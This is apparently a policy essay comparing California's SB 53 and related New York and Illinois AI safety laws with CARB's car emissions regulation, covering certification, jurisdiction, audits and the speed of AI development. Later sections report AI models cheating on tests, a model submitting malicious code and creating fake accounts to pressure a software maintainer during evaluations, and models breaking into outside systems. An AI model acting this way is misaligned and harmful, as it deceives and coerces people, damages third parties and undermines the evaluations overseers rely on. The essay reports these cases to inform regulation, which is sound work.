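CARB must certify a car before anyone can sell it in California. The closest US equivalent for AI is federal and voluntary. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. Kevin Hassett, a White House official, then spoke of releasing future models only "after they've been proven safe", but the executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary process, according to CSIS. CAISI, the federal testing office, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. These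 agreements give the government information about the models but no power to block their release, as CARB can do with car sales by refusing certification.

Approval before sale would also come too late for the risks of using a model inside the company.

Withdrawing a model is much easier than withdrawing a car. Volkswagen had to repair or buy back hundreds of thousands of vehicles. Most leading models run on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can change or switch off a model for every user at once. A regulator that acts late can therefore still achieve a lot. However, a developer can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights, since anyone can keep a copy.

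### Could a developer leave California?

SB 53 would probably still apply to a developer that moved its headquarters to Texas. The law defines the companies it covers by computing power and revenue, and New York and Illinois already regulate developers that are mostly based in California. The developer would probably also have to stop serving Californians to have a strong case that the law no longer applied.

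It is technically easier for an AI company to block users in one state than for a carmaker to close its network of dealers there. But blocking them would be expensive, and more so if the company also wanted to avoid the states that have followed California. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois together make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market. The states using California's car standards had about the same share of new car registrations. Even if the lawmakers' estimate is double the true figure, those three states would be far too much of the market to give up over a disclosure law.

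A stricter law might lead developers to move some research out of California. If the state capped the use of AI to design new AI systems, a developer could do that research in another state and still sell to Californians. This is a more realistic threat than leaving the California market.

California has some leverage over AI companies that CARB lacked over carmakers, because the AI companies are in the state. General Motors' engineers worked in Michigan, beyond the reach of California's employment law. SB 53 and the state's general whistleblower law protect California-based employees who report violations of the act, according to Kodama and Chen. A state without a laboratory depends heavily on these employees for information about unreleased models. A company can fairly easily train its next model in another state's data center, but moving its researchers is harder, and some of them would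 rather change employers than move.

The companies also have leverage over the state, which does not want to lose them. California's legislators dropped outside audits from SB 53, while Illinois, where no leading developer has its headquarters, kept its audit requirement. Distance alone does not explain the difference, because New York is also far from Silicon Valley and dropped its audit requirement after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois had the advantage that OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out of the lobbying campaign against its law.

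### How New York and Illinois followed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with California's exact wording, and that legislators negotiated some stronger terms back in. When she signed the act in December, she said it created "a unified benchmark" among the leading technology states, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). She signed the final amendments in March 2026.

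The final act requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It drops the bill's whistleblower protections, but it gives companies less time to report incidents and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. It also gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. This power is closer to CARB's authority than anything in SB 53, under which only the legislature can add requirements.

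Illinois started from much the same text and added a yearly independent audit. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act, which mostly means whether it has followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could easily pass. Illinois also lets its emergency management agency charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law, a small version of the special funds that pay for most of CARB's work.

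| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025, for companies that signed |
| Training threshold (operations) | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
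| Outside checks | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

All three states also have a shorter deadline, 24 hours, for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### One framework for several governments

Developers have started to write one compliance document for several governments. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework for complying with both SB 53 and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). It covers the four risks on the EU's list, which are cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. SB 53 doesn't require companies to assess manipulation, so OpenAI seems to have made the document broad enough for both. Anthropic uses its framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and keeps a separate voluntary policy that can go further.

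The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), describes the three state laws as "essentially a national framework". This is right for disclosure, where state rules have a stronger national effect than they did for cars. A carmaker could save money by selling a dirtier version in Ohio, but a developer saves nothing by withholding a published document from Ohioans, who can read it online anyway.

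California's exhaust limits changed cars, but it is much less clear that SB 53, which lets each company choose its own danger thresholds, has changed AI models. SB 53 also required little that was new to the leading companies. Anthropic has published its own risk policy since 2023 and says the law formalizes what responsible developers were already doing. CARB's most influential rules, by contrast, required things that carmakers were not doing and often said they could not do.

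California is only partly responsible for the similarity between American and European rules. CSIS traces the 10^26 threshold to a 2023 executive order by President Biden and thinks the rules are alike mainly because the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups helped shape them. California was the first state to make these practices compulsory, so companies can no longer legally drop their frameworks. This has created a de facto national standard for disclosure, but not yet for safety.

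Illinois's audits may eventually change that, if auditors agree on what an adequate framework contains. The companies disagree about how far states should go. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), accepts audits as part of the common core of state rules behind "reverse federalism" but warns against "policy creep". Anthropic has backed progressively stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, a strategy that Terms.Law (2026), a legal commentary site, calls a ratchet. Other states could not do this with car rules, because section 177 let them copy California's rules but not go beyond them.

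### Years for cars, months for models

Carmakers get at least two years' notice before another state can apply California's standards, and they often want much more. AI models change too quickly for this process. Anthropic gave selected users access to Mythos in April 2026 and had reached Mythos 5.2 by November. A 19-month review starting that April, as long as the one for the Advanced Clean Cars II waiver, would have ended in November 2027. Even Illinois's audits will not start until 18 months after the governor signed the law.

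The tests go out of date as well. AISI measured how hard a math problem models could solve without writing down any steps. Earlier models managed problems that would take a strong student about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra managed one that would take about 40. peralice wrote that models often kept cheating even when they were obviously in a test, but testing Fable 5.2 overturned that conclusion four days later.

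Some of the difference in speed helps regulators. Carmakers needed years partly because they had to redesign engines and build factories to make millions of catalysts. A developer can add a filter or a monitor to a hosted model without any of that, so a state can reasonably demand it sooner. Rules about procedure also last longer than rules about a particular product. A duty to assess every new model and report incidents within 72 hours still applies when the next model comes out. CARB's diagnostics rules lasted for a similar reason, because they specified most of the required results and let manufacturers choose the method.

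CARB's long-range targets are harder to imitate. CARB set its first electric car quota eight years in advance, but AI changes so quickly that a numerical limit set now for the models of 2034 would be guesswork. An AI regulator would also have less time to correct a mistake, because several generations of models could be released between reviews.

### Where the harm falls

Smog was local and visible. Los Angeles residents paid more for cleaner cars and breathed cleaner air as a result. A dangerous AI model could hurt people anywhere, and the mass casualties that SB 53 is meant to prevent have not happened.

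However, the risk is no longer entirely hypothetical. In July 2026, during AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026). Anthropic is a Californian company, AISI is part of the British government, and the software project had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face the same month. Neither incident gives California a local problem comparable to smog.

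Critics of state regulation object that its effects cross state lines. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Reason, a libertarian magazine, that state experiments work only if they stay contained: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that many state AI laws impose out-of-state costs that far outweigh the local benefits.

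Their comparison is lopsided because it counts costs everywhere but benefits only within the state. If a California rule prevents a cyberattack, people in Ohio may benefit as much as Californians. But this is also a good argument for a national rule, since a state that gets only a fraction of the benefit has a weaker reason to regulate its most valuable industry. California did regulate greenhouse gases, whose effects are also spread around the world, but its exemption first ran into serious trouble over those rules.

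### The security argument for federal control

The federal government's access to classified information matters most for tests of weapons knowledge, because the tester has to know which answers would really help someone make a nerve agent. Lehane would leave highly technical reviews in general to federal experts, though OpenAI has an interest in dealing with one regulator.

Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous, whereas a car that fails an emissions test only produces dirty exhaust, which the laboratory collects in bags. AISI is a specialist body backed by a national government, yet in one incident models attacked outsiders during its tests. It has since done extensive work on its security and monitoring. A new state laboratory would have to solve the same problems with less experience.

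States could leave this kind of testing to federal experts and still protect whistleblowers, collect incident reports and check whether a company follows its framework. None of this requires classified information. States could also require developers to pass a test that the federal government runs. New York's law already does something similar for incident reporting by letting its new office approve federal rules as an alternative standard, according to Davis Polk.

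This division of labor would depend on the federal government continuing to test models and sharing enough of the results. States would also lose the kind of independent check that CARB provided in the Volkswagen case.
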